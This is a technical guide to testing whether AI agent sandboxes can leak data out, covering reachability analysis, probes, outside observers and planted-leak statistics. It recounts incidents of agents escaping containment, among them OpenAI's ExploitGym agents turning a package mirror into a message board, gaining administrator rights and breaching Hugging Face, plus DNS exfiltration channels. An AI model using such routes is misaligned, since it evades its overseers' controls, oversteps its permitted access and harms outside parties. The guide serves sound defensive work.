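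In one version, the formula represents a packet by its protocol (8 bits), two addresses (32 bits each) and two port numbers (16 bits each). That makes 104 bits, or about 2 × 10³¹ possible combinations. A tester who tried a billion a second would need hundreds of trillions of years to try them all. The solver treats the 104 bits as unknowns. Each link in the network is open only to packets that meet certain conditions. For example, a packet can leave a machine only if its source address is that machine's own. The solver looks for values of the 104 bits for which the open links form a path from A to B. If it finds some, the tester has a specific path to investigate. If none exist, no packet can get from A to B in the network as modelled.

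Backes and colleagues measured two solvers on 10,000 randomly chosen snapshots from December 2018. MonoSAT took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6, while Soufflé took a median of 5.1 seconds and at most 45.1. On artificial networks, MonoSAT usually handled 100,000 machines, while Soufflé usually handled 10,000 and never 100,000. Soufflé was faster on one artificial design with 10,000 machines and a vast number of distinct paths. It took 81 seconds, while MonoSAT took almost an hour because it had to run again for each path. That delay comes from listing every path, but one path that a claim of isolation doesn't list is enough to refute it.

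Customers can use this kind of analysis without writing any formal logic. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* describes Amazon's VPC Reachability Analyzer, which uses the Tiros model. A user names a source and a destination, and according to AWS the service returns the details of a path between them or, if there is none, identifies the component that blocks it. *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how another tool, Batfish, analyses a snapshot that combines AWS settings with the configuration of a company's own routers. Backes and colleagues noted that the published results for Batfish covered only a few dozen routers, though in complex routing scenarios, so the figures for the two tools are not directly comparable.

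A reviewer should check the query before relying on a clean result. The scaling tests for Tiros covered paths from the internet to the machines, which is the usual concern with intruders. A claim about outbound channels needs a query for paths from the sandbox to the internet, since firewall rules can differ by direction. The query should also leave the protocol and ports unspecified, because a result for one port covers only that port. The published Tiros formulas describe IPv4 addresses, so the reviewer should ask separately about IPv6.

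### A chain of permitted links

Suppose a network has four nodes: a sandbox, a package mirror, a gateway and the internet. The rules let the sandbox contact the mirror, the mirror contact the gateway, and the gateway forward traffic to the internet. The sandbox has no route to the gateway or to the internet.

If a reviewer asks whether a packet from the sandbox can reach the internet, the solver will answer no. That answer is correct, because the mirror doesn't forward the sandbox's packets but sends new requests of its own. To find out whether the sandbox can influence what reaches the internet, the reviewer needs a rule about chains. Backes and colleagues use such a rule for remote logins, where a user may log in to one machine and from there to the next. Adapted to this network, it reads:

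A can influence B if there is a permitted link from A to B. A can also influence C if A can influence B and there is a permitted link from B to C.

The solver applies these two lines until they yield nothing new. The first line gives the three permitted links. The second line adds that the sandbox can influence the gateway and the mirror can influence the internet. Applying the second line again adds that the sandbox can influence the internet, and no further pairs follow.

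A developer could therefore truthfully report that no packet from the sandbox can reach the internet, even though the sandbox has an outbound channel through the mirror. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an environment that had this general kind of chain.

The chain rule can overstate what the sandbox can reach, because it assumes that every node passes on whatever it receives. A mirror that only hands out stored packages would pass on nothing. The result is therefore a reason to examine the mirror, but it doesn't prove that the mirror leaks. An operator can also break the chain by filling the mirror in advance and removing its link to the gateway. The solver would then find that the sandbox can influence only the mirror.

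For a claim about outbound channels, the reviewer should draw a link in every direction in which data can travel, whichever side starts the connection. Firewall rules usually specify who may start a connection, but data can flow both ways once it is open. Suppose the operator forbids the mirror to start any connections but lets a monitoring program beyond the gateway connect to the mirror and collect its logs. A diagram based on the firewall rules would show a link into the mirror and none out of it, so the solver would find no chain. Yet the logs contain the names of the packages that the sandbox requested, so the sandbox can send data out through its choice of names.

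### Where a clean result can be wrong

Backes and colleagues report that an investment firm used Tiros to check new network designs before deployment, and that such proofs assure "the absence of possible data exfiltration paths". That is a fair description for packets within the model, but it would be too strong as a claim about every way data could leave.

The model may contain errors. The version of Tiros for Soufflé has more than 240 rules about how AWS networks behave, and a mistake in one of them could produce wrong answers for every network that uses the component it describes. Amazon maintains three versions of the rules because its solvers have different strengths. Comparing the answers from these versions could expose a mistake in one of them, but not a misunderstanding that all three share.

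According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the service's model leaves out firewall rules based on lists of domain names and, for some load balancers, the equipment behind the entry point. The first gap matters for AI sandboxes because developers often limit an agent to a short list of named websites. If that list is the main control, the analysis cannot confirm that it works, so a tester has to try it.

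The analysis also does not cover software flaws. The solver assumes that each component follows its specification, so it treats a firewall with a bug that lets certain packets through the same as a correct one. The formula leaves out socket files, open handles and timing signals, so the inspection list is still needed after a clean result.

Finally, the result describes the network only at the moment of the snapshot. An engineer may open a port an hour later to fix an unrelated problem. A typical analysis takes only seconds, so an operator can repeat it before and after every run. Two clean results still don't exclude a change that somebody made and reversed during the run, so the reviewer should also ask for the record of configuration changes for that period.

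## Checking the services the system is allowed to reach

Few sandboxes are completely sealed. Agents usually need public packages, access to a model, and name lookup, which most programs do before they connect to anything. Evaluators need logs, and input files and results often sit in storage that other people also use. Firewall rules can limit the system to these services, but they don't control what a service does with a request, so the reviewer has to examine each service separately.

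### Four questions for each service

1. Can the service reach anything further out?
2. Can the system write to it?
3. Can another party read what the system wrote?
4. Who holds the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to it?

A service the system is allowed to reach gives it an outbound channel if the service can connect outside the boundary and the system can influence what the service sends. A channel also exists if the system can write to the service and someone outside the boundary can read the result, even if the service has no internet connection. The credentials a program uses determine how much it can do on the service and whether anyone can tell from the logs which program did it.

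| Service | Reach | Writing | Readers | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Does it download missing packages on request? | Can a request add files or cached copies? | Do other sandboxes use the same mirror? | Do all agents share one account? |
| Name server | Does it forward names it does not know? | Does each query leave a record? | Who runs the servers that receive forwarded queries? | Does it answer anyone who asks? |
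| Model interface | Does it offer extras such as web search? | How much text can each request hold? | Who can read stored requests? | Is the key inside the sandbox? |
| Log collector | Does it pass logs to other systems? | Can the agent choose the text of an entry? | Which people and programs read the logs? | Can the key also read or delete entries? |
| Shared storage | Does anything copy the files elsewhere? | Which folders accept new files? | Can outsiders open any of those folders? | What else does the same account give access to? |

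Writing to a service means causing any lasting change there, not just uploading files. An account that is only allowed to install packages can still write if each request leaves a record on the package mirror. A permission named "install" or "read" therefore doesn't establish that the system can't write, and the reviewer has to check what the service stores when the sandbox uses it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

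ExploitGym uses 898 tasks to measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. When OpenAI ran it in July 2026, the sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines to fetch packages from public registries. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, it intended this arrangement to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. OpenAI's first disclosure described the sandboxes' network access as limited to installing packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

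Agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a task that linked to online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it. From the next day on, more agents found such notes, and the service became a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a software flaw, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them write to it.

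On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package service. The same day, other agents used a second permitted service, a web cache, to create a repository on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that this second episode was connected with the July intrusion. The case is still useful to a reviewer because a service meant for fetching web content also passed on requests that changed something outside the boundary.

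An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access at about this time, but the runs continued. Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, where they recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

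Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable late on 4 July. Staff investigated on 5 July, found that agents had administrator-level control, and took the service offline. They rebuilt it without the shared credentials, blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but this did not prove that the repair had worked. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, about 35 hours after the failed attempts, an agent reached a public website.

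Agents had a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then got out through the package service. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

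Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity under the package service's accounts led OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July, informed Hugging Face, and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, 92 days after the first file.

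Independent evidence supports part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied transcripts and messages at OpenAI on behalf of METR for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that any agent allowed to install packages could write to the July message board. As they understood it, the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the earlier warnings.

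### Which parts of the claim were false

OpenAI's statement that the sandbox had no direct internet access was true, and the refused connection on 9 July supports it. As in the earlier four-node example, the route out went through a service that the sandbox was allowed to reach. The statement that network access was limited to installing packages was false. OpenAI also meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but they were not. If the boundary surrounds a single sandbox, every other sandbox is outside it, so a note that an agent in another sandbox can read has already crossed the boundary.

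No reviewer could have listed the unknown flaws in advance. The message board was easier to foresee because in May the service could reach the internet, and agents, many using the same credentials, could write to it and read what other agents wrote. A tester could have shown most of this by saving a file from one sandbox and opening it from another. OpenAI has not published what its validation of the sandbox covered, so it is unclear whether anyone tried this.

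By 27 June, OpenAI staff had evidence that contradicted the claim. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. They treated the outage as a compromised server. Their repairs removed the shared credentials, but agents soon found another way to write. A reviewer should ask for past alerts and outages on every permitted service and check whether anyone revised the isolation claim afterwards.

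### The network redesign

As emergency measures, OpenAI initially denied all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes, required each to run in a small virtual machine, and blocked the package service before removing it from that environment. The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster, the group of machines that hosts the sandboxes. An agent that takes over its virtual machine may be able to defeat the sandbox layer, but the cluster layer should still isolate it.

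OpenAI does not allow high-risk and untrusted workloads to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but they may use a cached internet service where a workflow requires it. Other research workloads may also use the cached service, and OpenAI decides case by case whether the service may fetch live pages for them. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services, and adding automated tests and tripwires. These measures are meant to prevent a single compromised workload or service from giving an agent internet access.

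Whether two layers achieve this depends on how independent they are. Suppose each layer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of containing a hole. If the holes are independent, both layers have one in only one case in 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package service, a single flaw in that service bypasses both. A second network layer alone would therefore not have prevented the July incident. The restrictions on supporting services are at least as important, and a reviewer should ask which services both layers allow.

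Another failure followed within weeks. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported in September that a model in training had reached the internet through a gap in name lookup. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A name server is easy to overlook because nearly all software uses one, and a rule that blocks web traffic may leave it reachable.

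In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation as a further step. OpenAI had also set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. It is better for a developer to learn of such flaws from its own tests than from another company's incident report. A reviewer who reads that a system has "two independent layers" should ask for the results of such tests, since the phrase describes only the design.

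### Name lookups in Amazon's sandbox

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for AI agents, includes a Code Interpreter in which agents run Python code. Its Sandbox mode allowed name lookups, although customers could easily take the mode for complete isolation and the environment reported that network access was disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes research, published in March 2026, showing that these lookups could carry data out.

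AWS judged this intended behaviour, not a vulnerability. Its spokesperson told the magazine CSO, in a report reposted on longform.social, that AWS enabled lookups so that operations on S3, Amazon's storage service, would work. That explains why the sandbox needs to look up storage addresses, but not why it should be able to send queries about any other name.

The security company BeyondTrust (2026), whose researcher reported the behaviour, published a timeline of AWS's replies. By 17 November 2025 AWS had rolled back an initial fix, and on 23 December it said it would change the description of Sandbox mode instead. It closed the lookup channel after all on 15 April 2026, a month after the research came out. AWS's *Resource management* now states that Sandbox mode "Provides limited external network access to AWS services", including S3. This is more accurate than claiming complete isolation,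 but it doesn't mention name lookups, so a tester still has to try them.

The four questions need separate answers for S3. According to AWS, the role (set of permissions) that a customer assigns to a custom interpreter determines which AWS resources the code can access. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a default role in one starter kit could read all of an account's S3 storage and had full access to the account's stored secrets. Blocking lookups does not reduce the role's permissions. If the role can also write to storage that outsiders can read, the code can send data out through that storage.

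One security specialist quoted by the magazine advised customers to move critical work to VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a customer's private network. AWS says this mode keeps the interpreter isolated from the public internet. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, a retest from 26 April, the developer Gębala found that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode but that VPC mode still let lookups out unless the customer added a firewall for them. Customers who followed the advice after mid-April could therefore have ended up less isolated on this one channel than before. This is a single developer's result, but a reviewer can easily repeat the check in the customer's own account.

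In July, AWS disclosed a separate flaw in a tool that installs packages in the same interpreter. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) says the flaw might let an authenticated user run commands inside the sandbox. That is a reason to update the tool, but it is not evidence of another way out of the sandbox.

### Removing, copying or monitoring a service

An operator who finds that a service is an outbound channel can remove it, replace it with a read-only copy, or keep it and monitor its use. Removal supports an isolation claim most strongly, because no later flaw in the service can matter. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions.

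Removing a service makes some tasks impossible, and OpenAI's experience suggests that agents given impossible tasks are more likely to try to get past the boundary. The agents that first misused the package service in May were looking for files they could not reach. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of these tasks were unsolved for reasons other than a missing service, but an operator who removes a service should also remove or repair the tasks that need it.

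A read-only copy keeps more of the work possible. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored version of the web. The equivalent for packages is a fixed collection that staff fill in advance. Somebody has to choose, store and update the contents, and an agent may fail a task because one package is missing. A stored web also makes some evaluations less realistic, because it cannot respond to an agent as a live website does.

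The reviewer should check that the copy is a true copy, which returns an error when something is missing, and not a cache, which fetches the missing item from outside. A request from the sandbox to a cache can cause outside traffic and change what other users find on the service. Even with a true copy, agents that share a server may be able to signal to one another through request logs or changes in speed. Giving each sandbox its own copy on a read-only disk removes the shared server, but it takes more storage and makes updates slower.

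Monitoring interferes least with the work, but it leaves the channel open, so the claim has to list the service as a permitted flow. It can also require a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That system examines the models' reasoning and actions, whereas a simple record of package requests would require far less computing power. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with knowledge of the incident, so this result probably overstates how well they would do against something unfamiliar.

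An alert also has to lead to action, and on 27 June it did not. In the September case, the model ran for about two and three-quarter hours in all after it reached the internet. Monitoring with a delay that long, like a limit on the data rate, can help protect a large file of model weights, but not a password.

The delays to OpenAI's research give a rough idea of how much time can be lost by making these choices late. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that a large training run restarted only on 28 August, more than five weeks after the disclosure. The company was also improving its monitoring and model training during that time, so the changes to shared services account for only part of the delay.

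For high-risk work, an operator should remove any service the tasks don't need. If the tasks need packages or web pages, the operator should supply fixed copies. The operator can often remove the name server too, because a short local list of names and addresses can cover the few services that remain. Logs can travel one way, to a collector that the sandbox cannot read. The model interface is harder to replace, because each request is new and an agent cannot work without the replies. It usually has to stay open under monitoring, with its access key kept outside the sandbox and extra features, such as web search, switched off.

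## Probing the boundary before the system runs

After an operator has restricted what an agent can reach, a tester can check the restrictions with probes, which are deliberate attempts to cross the boundary. Probes can expose faults that a review of the configuration would miss, such as a bug in a firewall or a list of allowed websites that an analysis tool doesn't model. In a sound procedure, the tester runs the probes as the agent would run them, watches from both inside and outside the boundary, confirms that permitted actions still work, plants some leaks to see whether the observers notice them, and does not let the agent start if any forbidden probe succeeds.

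### Running probes as the agent

A firewall rule tied to the agent's user account doesn't apply to an administrator, so an administrator's probe doesn't test that rule, even on the same machine. Likewise, a probe from a separate test container tests that container's network namespace, not the agent's. The tester should therefore start each probe the way the harness starts the agent's commands, from the same machine image and under the same account. If the boundary contains several machines, as in a cybersecurity exercise with a simulated company, the tester should probe from each one.

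In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly thorough version of this step. They ran twelve coding agents on 89 programming tasks to measure how much ordinary security restrictions reduce the agents' success. Under the strictest policy, all traffic must go through a proxy that allows only 205 listed domains and the address of the agent's own model provider. A suite of probes runs once in each sandbox before the agent starts. Direct probes attempt each forbidden action. Adversarial probes attempt the same kind of action by a less obvious route, such as through an unusual port or from a child process, because a rule may restrict one program but not the programs it starts. Enablement probes check that permitted actions still work.

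*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes OpenParallax, an open-source personal agent that runs the language model's side of the conversation in one process and the tools in another. At every launch, the first process tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to an unauthorised address and inspect the process that runs the tools. All four attempts should fail. The same process later acts for the model, so the attempts test the restrictions that will apply to the agent.

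Using the agent's own image can produce a false pass. Many images contain only the software a task needs, so a probe may fail because the image lacks the program it calls. A poorly written script would count this as a successful block. The tester should first run the probe against an address the agent is allowed to reach, to confirm that the probe works. The probe should also record the exact error.

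The tester also has to clean up, because the agent could learn from leftover files that a test took place and which routes it covered. Davidovich and colleagues' suite deletes its working files and checks that they are gone before the agent begins.

### Watching from outside

A probe inside the sandbox can report only what comes back to it. If a firewall blocks incoming replies but lets outgoing packets through, the probe times out and reports failure even though its packet has reached the internet. That packet is a leak, because the claim being tested is about outbound channels.

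Error messages can mislead too. In Davidovich and colleagues' set-up, the proxy answers a request for an unlisted domain with 403, the web's standard code for "forbidden". Ordinary websites use the same code, so a tester who checks only the code can't tell whether the proxy stopped the request or a distant website received and refused it.

The tester needs an observer outside the boundary. For ordinary connections, this can be a server the tester controls that records whatever arrives. For name lookups, the tester can run the name server for a test domain and log any query that the sandbox's own name server forwards to it. A recorder on the host's outward connection covers traffic to other addresses. For a shared service, the simplest observer is a second sandbox that tries to read what the first one wrote. Each probe should carry its own random marker so that the tester can match an arrival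 to the attempt that caused it.

| Result inside | Outside observer saw nothing | Outside observer saw the marker |
|---|---|---|
| The probe failed | Supports a block, if the target and the observer were working | Data can leave even though no reply returns |
| The probe succeeded | Something nearer may have answered, such as a cache | The path is open |

The "supports a block" result depends on the target as well as the observer, because from inside the boundary, a server that is switched off looks the same as one that a firewall blocks. RecreationWorld's Windows version had this weakness, since it tried a forbidden address only when a suitable one was available. A tester can address this by checking that the server responds to an unrestricted machine shortly before and after the probes.

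The observer also has to keep watching after the last probe. If a log collector forwards its entries once an hour, an observer who stops after five minutes will miss a marker that leaves through the collector.

### Checking that permitted actions work

If a sandbox's network is completely down, all the forbidden probes will fail, just as they would under the correct rules. If the network recovers a minute later with the wrong rules, the agent will run in an environment that nobody has tested. Enablement probes guard against this by showing that the network was working when the forbidden probes failed.

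Including legitimate actions in a test stops the tester from giving full marks to a control that blocks everything. OpenParallax checks each action the model proposes before carrying it out, and Fokou tested this check with 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones. The strictest setting blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 legitimate ones. The default setting blocked 277 harmful actions and no legitimate ones. An operator who knew only how many harmful actions each setting blocked would choose the strictest, and might later switch it off because it interfered with the work.

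Agents given impossible tasks may also try to get past the boundary, as they did at OpenAI. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that a misconfiguration had made unsolvable. The model wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage and leaked no information. Anthropic now asks its test partners to confirm, before they run an evaluation, that each challenge can be solved in principle.

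Davidovich and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's tasks could still be completed under the strictest policy by replaying its reference solutions, which is a stronger test than opening one permitted web page. Of the 89 tasks, 50 still passed unchanged. The researchers wrote new solutions that complied with the policy for 32 others and concluded that the remaining seven had none. They kept all 89 in their main results to measure how much the policy reduced task completion.

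In *Arctic-SWE*, a paper on training coding agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same problem after sealing their sandboxes. Nine of the 500 problems in a widely used benchmark became impossible to grade because their tests contact the internet. Agents had solved all nine in runs with network access, but the tests timed out in every offline run. This difference is also modest evidence that the block worked, at least for the addresses those tests use.

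### What four published checks leave untested

Davidovich and colleagues, Fokou, and Liu and colleagues run their checks at startup. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead required a set of checks to pass before each experiment. They were measuring how much electricity agents use when their models are compressed, and had to stop the agents from reading hidden answers or faking success.

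| Design | When the checks run | Forbidden actions tried | If one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidovich and colleagues | Once per sandbox, before the agent starts | Every action the policy blocks, and ways around the blocks | Discard the sandbox and start a fresh one |
| Fokou | At every launch | Writing and reading host files, one kind of network connection, inspecting the process that runs the tools | Refuse to start |
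| Liu and colleagues | At the start of every sandbox | Connecting to three cloud metadata addresses | Fail the run |
| Abkin and colleagues | Before the experiment | Reading hidden files, writing files, starting processes, opening TCP connections | The experiment cannot go ahead |

The network checks differ most in the destinations they try. Liu and colleagues' startup probe tries the metadata address, where a cloud machine gets information about itself. This is a sensible target because that information can include credentials. But their policy also forbids direct connections to the rest of the internet, and the probe doesn't try one. On a machine with no metadata service, the probe would pass even if the network were unrestricted. Abkin and colleagues list only TCP connections, the kind that most web traffic uses. Name lookups normally use UDP and would need a separate probe. That omission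 matters little for keeping answers hidden from submitted code, but it would matter for a claim of "no outbound channel".

None of the four papers describes a test of whether data can leave through the permitted services. Davidovich and colleagues' list of 205 domains includes public code hosts, cloud storage and log collection services, many of which accept uploads from account holders. For these, an enablement probe confirms that an outbound channel is open. Davidovich and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how much the restrictions reduce performance, not how effective they are as security. Liu and colleagues leave a package proxy open, and OpenParallax's model process can still contact the model provider. Other evidence is needed to show whether data can leave through any of these services.

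The published checks also rely mostly on the probe's results from inside the boundary, although Davidovich and colleagues collect records from the proxy and the firewall during the runs. Under the strictest policy, 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records contained at least one refused outbound request, with a total of 5,250 refusals. The agents often ran into the restriction, but these counts don't rule out that something got past it, because a packet that bypasses the proxy leaves no refusal in the proxy's log.

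When counting blocked actions, the researchers excluded every run whose record was cut short, which left 6,194 of 9,612 runs across all policies. A shortened record can show that an agent hit a restriction, but not that it never did. The same rule should apply to the outside observer's records. If they have a gap, any leak the observer saw still counts, but the tester can't treat the missing period as free of leaks.

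None of the four sets of checks tests for covert channels, and Fokou expressly excludes leaks through timing and resource use. A startup check that takes seconds is too short for the long measurements that such channels require.

### Planting leaks to test the observers

An observer may report no leaks because none occurred or because it is broken. To tell the difference, the tester plants a positive control, a deliberate leak that the observers should detect. The tester opens a path to a server they control, sends a harmless random marker through it, and checks whether the observers raise an alarm. The people who read the alarms should not know when a leak is due. The schedule should also include periods without planted leaks to check for false alarms, because an observer that raises an alarm every hour could otherwise appear to detect every leak.

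Some published designs contain related checks. Abkin and colleagues planted a marker and required it to remain unseen while test code tried to reach forbidden material. They also required the program that grades the agents' repairs to accept a correct software library and reject the same library with a known defect. The grading test is a positive control, because a grader that accepted everything would fail it.

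Liu and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale by removing the isolation. In 60 trials with the network open and the repository history intact, 39 runs succeeded. An audit found that 19 of these had exploited this access, seven by fetching code over the network. The audit found no such behaviour in sealed runs. That clean result is more informative because the open runs showed that the audit can detect at least some cases. But the researchers hadn't planted the 19 cases, so they could not know how many others the audit missed.

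A tester can estimate a test's sensitivity, the share of real leaks it detects, by planting leaks and counting how many the observers notice. If they notice 18 of 20, the best single estimate is 90 percent. But with only 20 leaks, a less sensitive test could have done this well by luck, so the tester looks for the lowest sensitivity that is still reasonably compatible with the result.

Let *p* be the chance of noticing any one leak, and assume that it is the same for each leak and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. The chance of noticing at least 18 of 20 is then

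190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰.

The three terms are the chances of noticing exactly 18, 19 and 20 leaks. In the first, 190 is the number of ways to choose which two leaks go unnoticed. Setting the sum to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.717, so a test with a sensitivity of 71.7 percent would notice at least 18 of the 20 leaks only one time in twenty. The tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the sensitivity is at least about 72 percent, so the test could be missing more than a quarter of leaks of this kind.

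Even if the tester noticed 20 out of 20 planted leaks, the lower bound on sensitivity would be only about 86 percent. To support a sensitivity of at least 95 percent, the tester would have to plant 59 leaks and notice every one.

The two misses may be more useful than the overall figure. Suppose the tester planted ten leaks through ordinary connections, six through name lookups and four through shared storage, and both misses involved storage. The observers noticed all 16 leaks through the two network routes, which gives a lower bound of about 83 percent. They noticed only two of the four through storage, which gives a lower bound of just under 10 percent. The overall figure of 90 percent would then be misleading, since it depends mainly on how many leaks of each kind the tester chose to plant. A report should give a separate result for each route.

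The tester also has to find out why each missed leak went unnoticed. If it never left the sandbox, the tester should exclude it from the count. To keep the count fair, the tester should check whether each of the 20 leaks left, not just the two that were missed. If a missed leak did leave, the recorder may have failed to capture it, or the alarm rule may not have flagged it. The tester should repair the recorder in the first case and change the rule's threshold in the second, then check the result with fresh leaks, because repeating the same two would show only that the observers can now detect those two.

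Fokou's results illustrate this last problem. Early tests of OpenParallax revealed gaps in its rules, and Fokou closed them with new rules and 17 additional attack patterns before measuring the block rate of 277 out of 280. Fokou presents this as the normal way to refine a security policy, which it is, but the final figure probably overstates how well the system would handle attacks that weren't used to refine its rules.

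Planted leaks can also be easier to notice than real ones, since the person who plants them knows what the observers look for. AISI faced a similar difficulty with a monitor for cheating by models. AISI estimated how many cases the monitor missed by using examples that people had found by hand, but these may leave out cases that both people and the monitor overlook. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Likewise, a sensitivity of 72 percent for planted leaks may not hold for all the leaks an agent might devise.

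Planting a leak creates a path that could stay open by accident. The tester can limit the risk by using only meaningless data and a copy of the sandbox that shares the real observers. If the test has to use the real sandbox, the tester should remove the path and run the forbidden probes again before the agent starts.

### When to stop and how often to test

If a forbidden probe succeeds, the agent should not start. Fokou's system does not launch, and the system from Liu and colleagues marks the run as failed. Davidovich and colleagues discard the sandbox, log an infrastructure fault and try again with a fresh one. Replacing the sandbox is reasonable when it only failed to start properly, but doing so could hide an intermittent fault. If one sandbox in fifty has an open path at startup, some of the other forty-nine may develop one later. The operator should count the discarded sandboxes and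 halt the whole evaluation if the same probe succeeds more than once.

The check should cover the state of the sandbox, not just whether the set-up commands finished. Liu and colleagues used a set-up step to delete the later part of each repository's history, where an agent could find the answer. They allowed the step to fail without stopping the run, so that a slow clean-up wouldn't waste work. They now check that none of that history remains, whatever the commands reported. That check revealed that the control had been missing from an earlier run, but only after 240 training steps. The equivalent for a firewall is to try a forbidden connection instead of trusting a message that the rules loaded.

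NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, an official US catalogue of security measures, also calls for tests of this kind. Its control SC-7(10), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of information out of a system, and the accompanying guidance covers both intentional and accidental leaks.

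Other authorities specify how often to run these tests. Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026) requires them every year or after any significant change. A British defence control for suppliers, also reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires them at least every 12 months, covering both authorised and covert channels. The British wording suits an isolation claim better because it includes leaks through services the system is allowed to use.

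A yearly test is too infrequent for sandboxes that software creates and deletes many times a day. Anthropic's rules for test partners require them to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A practical compromise is to run the quick probes at every launch and repeat the full test, with planted leaks, after any significant change.

A reviewer should not accept "complies with SC-7(10)" as a test result, since the control sets no minimum sensitivity. A reference to NIST's catalogue also does not mean that anyone ran exfiltration tests. Davidovich and colleagues, for example, link their network restrictions to three of the catalogue's boundary controls, but not to SC-7(10), and they state that the links are not a claim of compliance. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays (versions of the catalogue tailored to particular uses) for AI systems, including agents. A reviewer should check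 whether a current overlay sets stricter requirements for the system in question.

### Using the model as a tester

A capable model can study a particular sandbox and look for weaknesses that a scripted test would miss because nobody anticipated them. Anthropic's August 2026 rules use this approach for partner organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards against cyber misuse. Before an evaluation, the partner has the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tells it to try to escape and to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which takes place without internet access and ideally with the whole sandbox inside a second one.

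This order makes sense because reading the configuration takes little effort and carries little risk, and the partner can repair any faults it reveals before the model attempts an escape. The second sandbox limits the damage if the attempt works. It should also record and answer the traffic that reaches it. Suppose a supplier has left the inner sandbox connected to the internet, as happened in the Irregular exercises. If the outer sandbox silently drops every packet, the model will find that no website responds and may report that it can't get out. The partner would then approve an environment that is open to the internet once someone removes the outer sandbox. With a recorder and a test server in the outer sandbox, the partner would see the same packets and find the fault.

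Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If an agent finds a way out in one run in a thousand, a single escape attempt will almost certainly fail, but an evaluation of a thousand runs has about a 63 percent chance of at least one escape.

Developers have found real faults in this way, including the new routes to the internet that OpenAI's models discovered. But this testing helps only with the environments it covers. Anthropic had been using its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, yet it concedes that its containment work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

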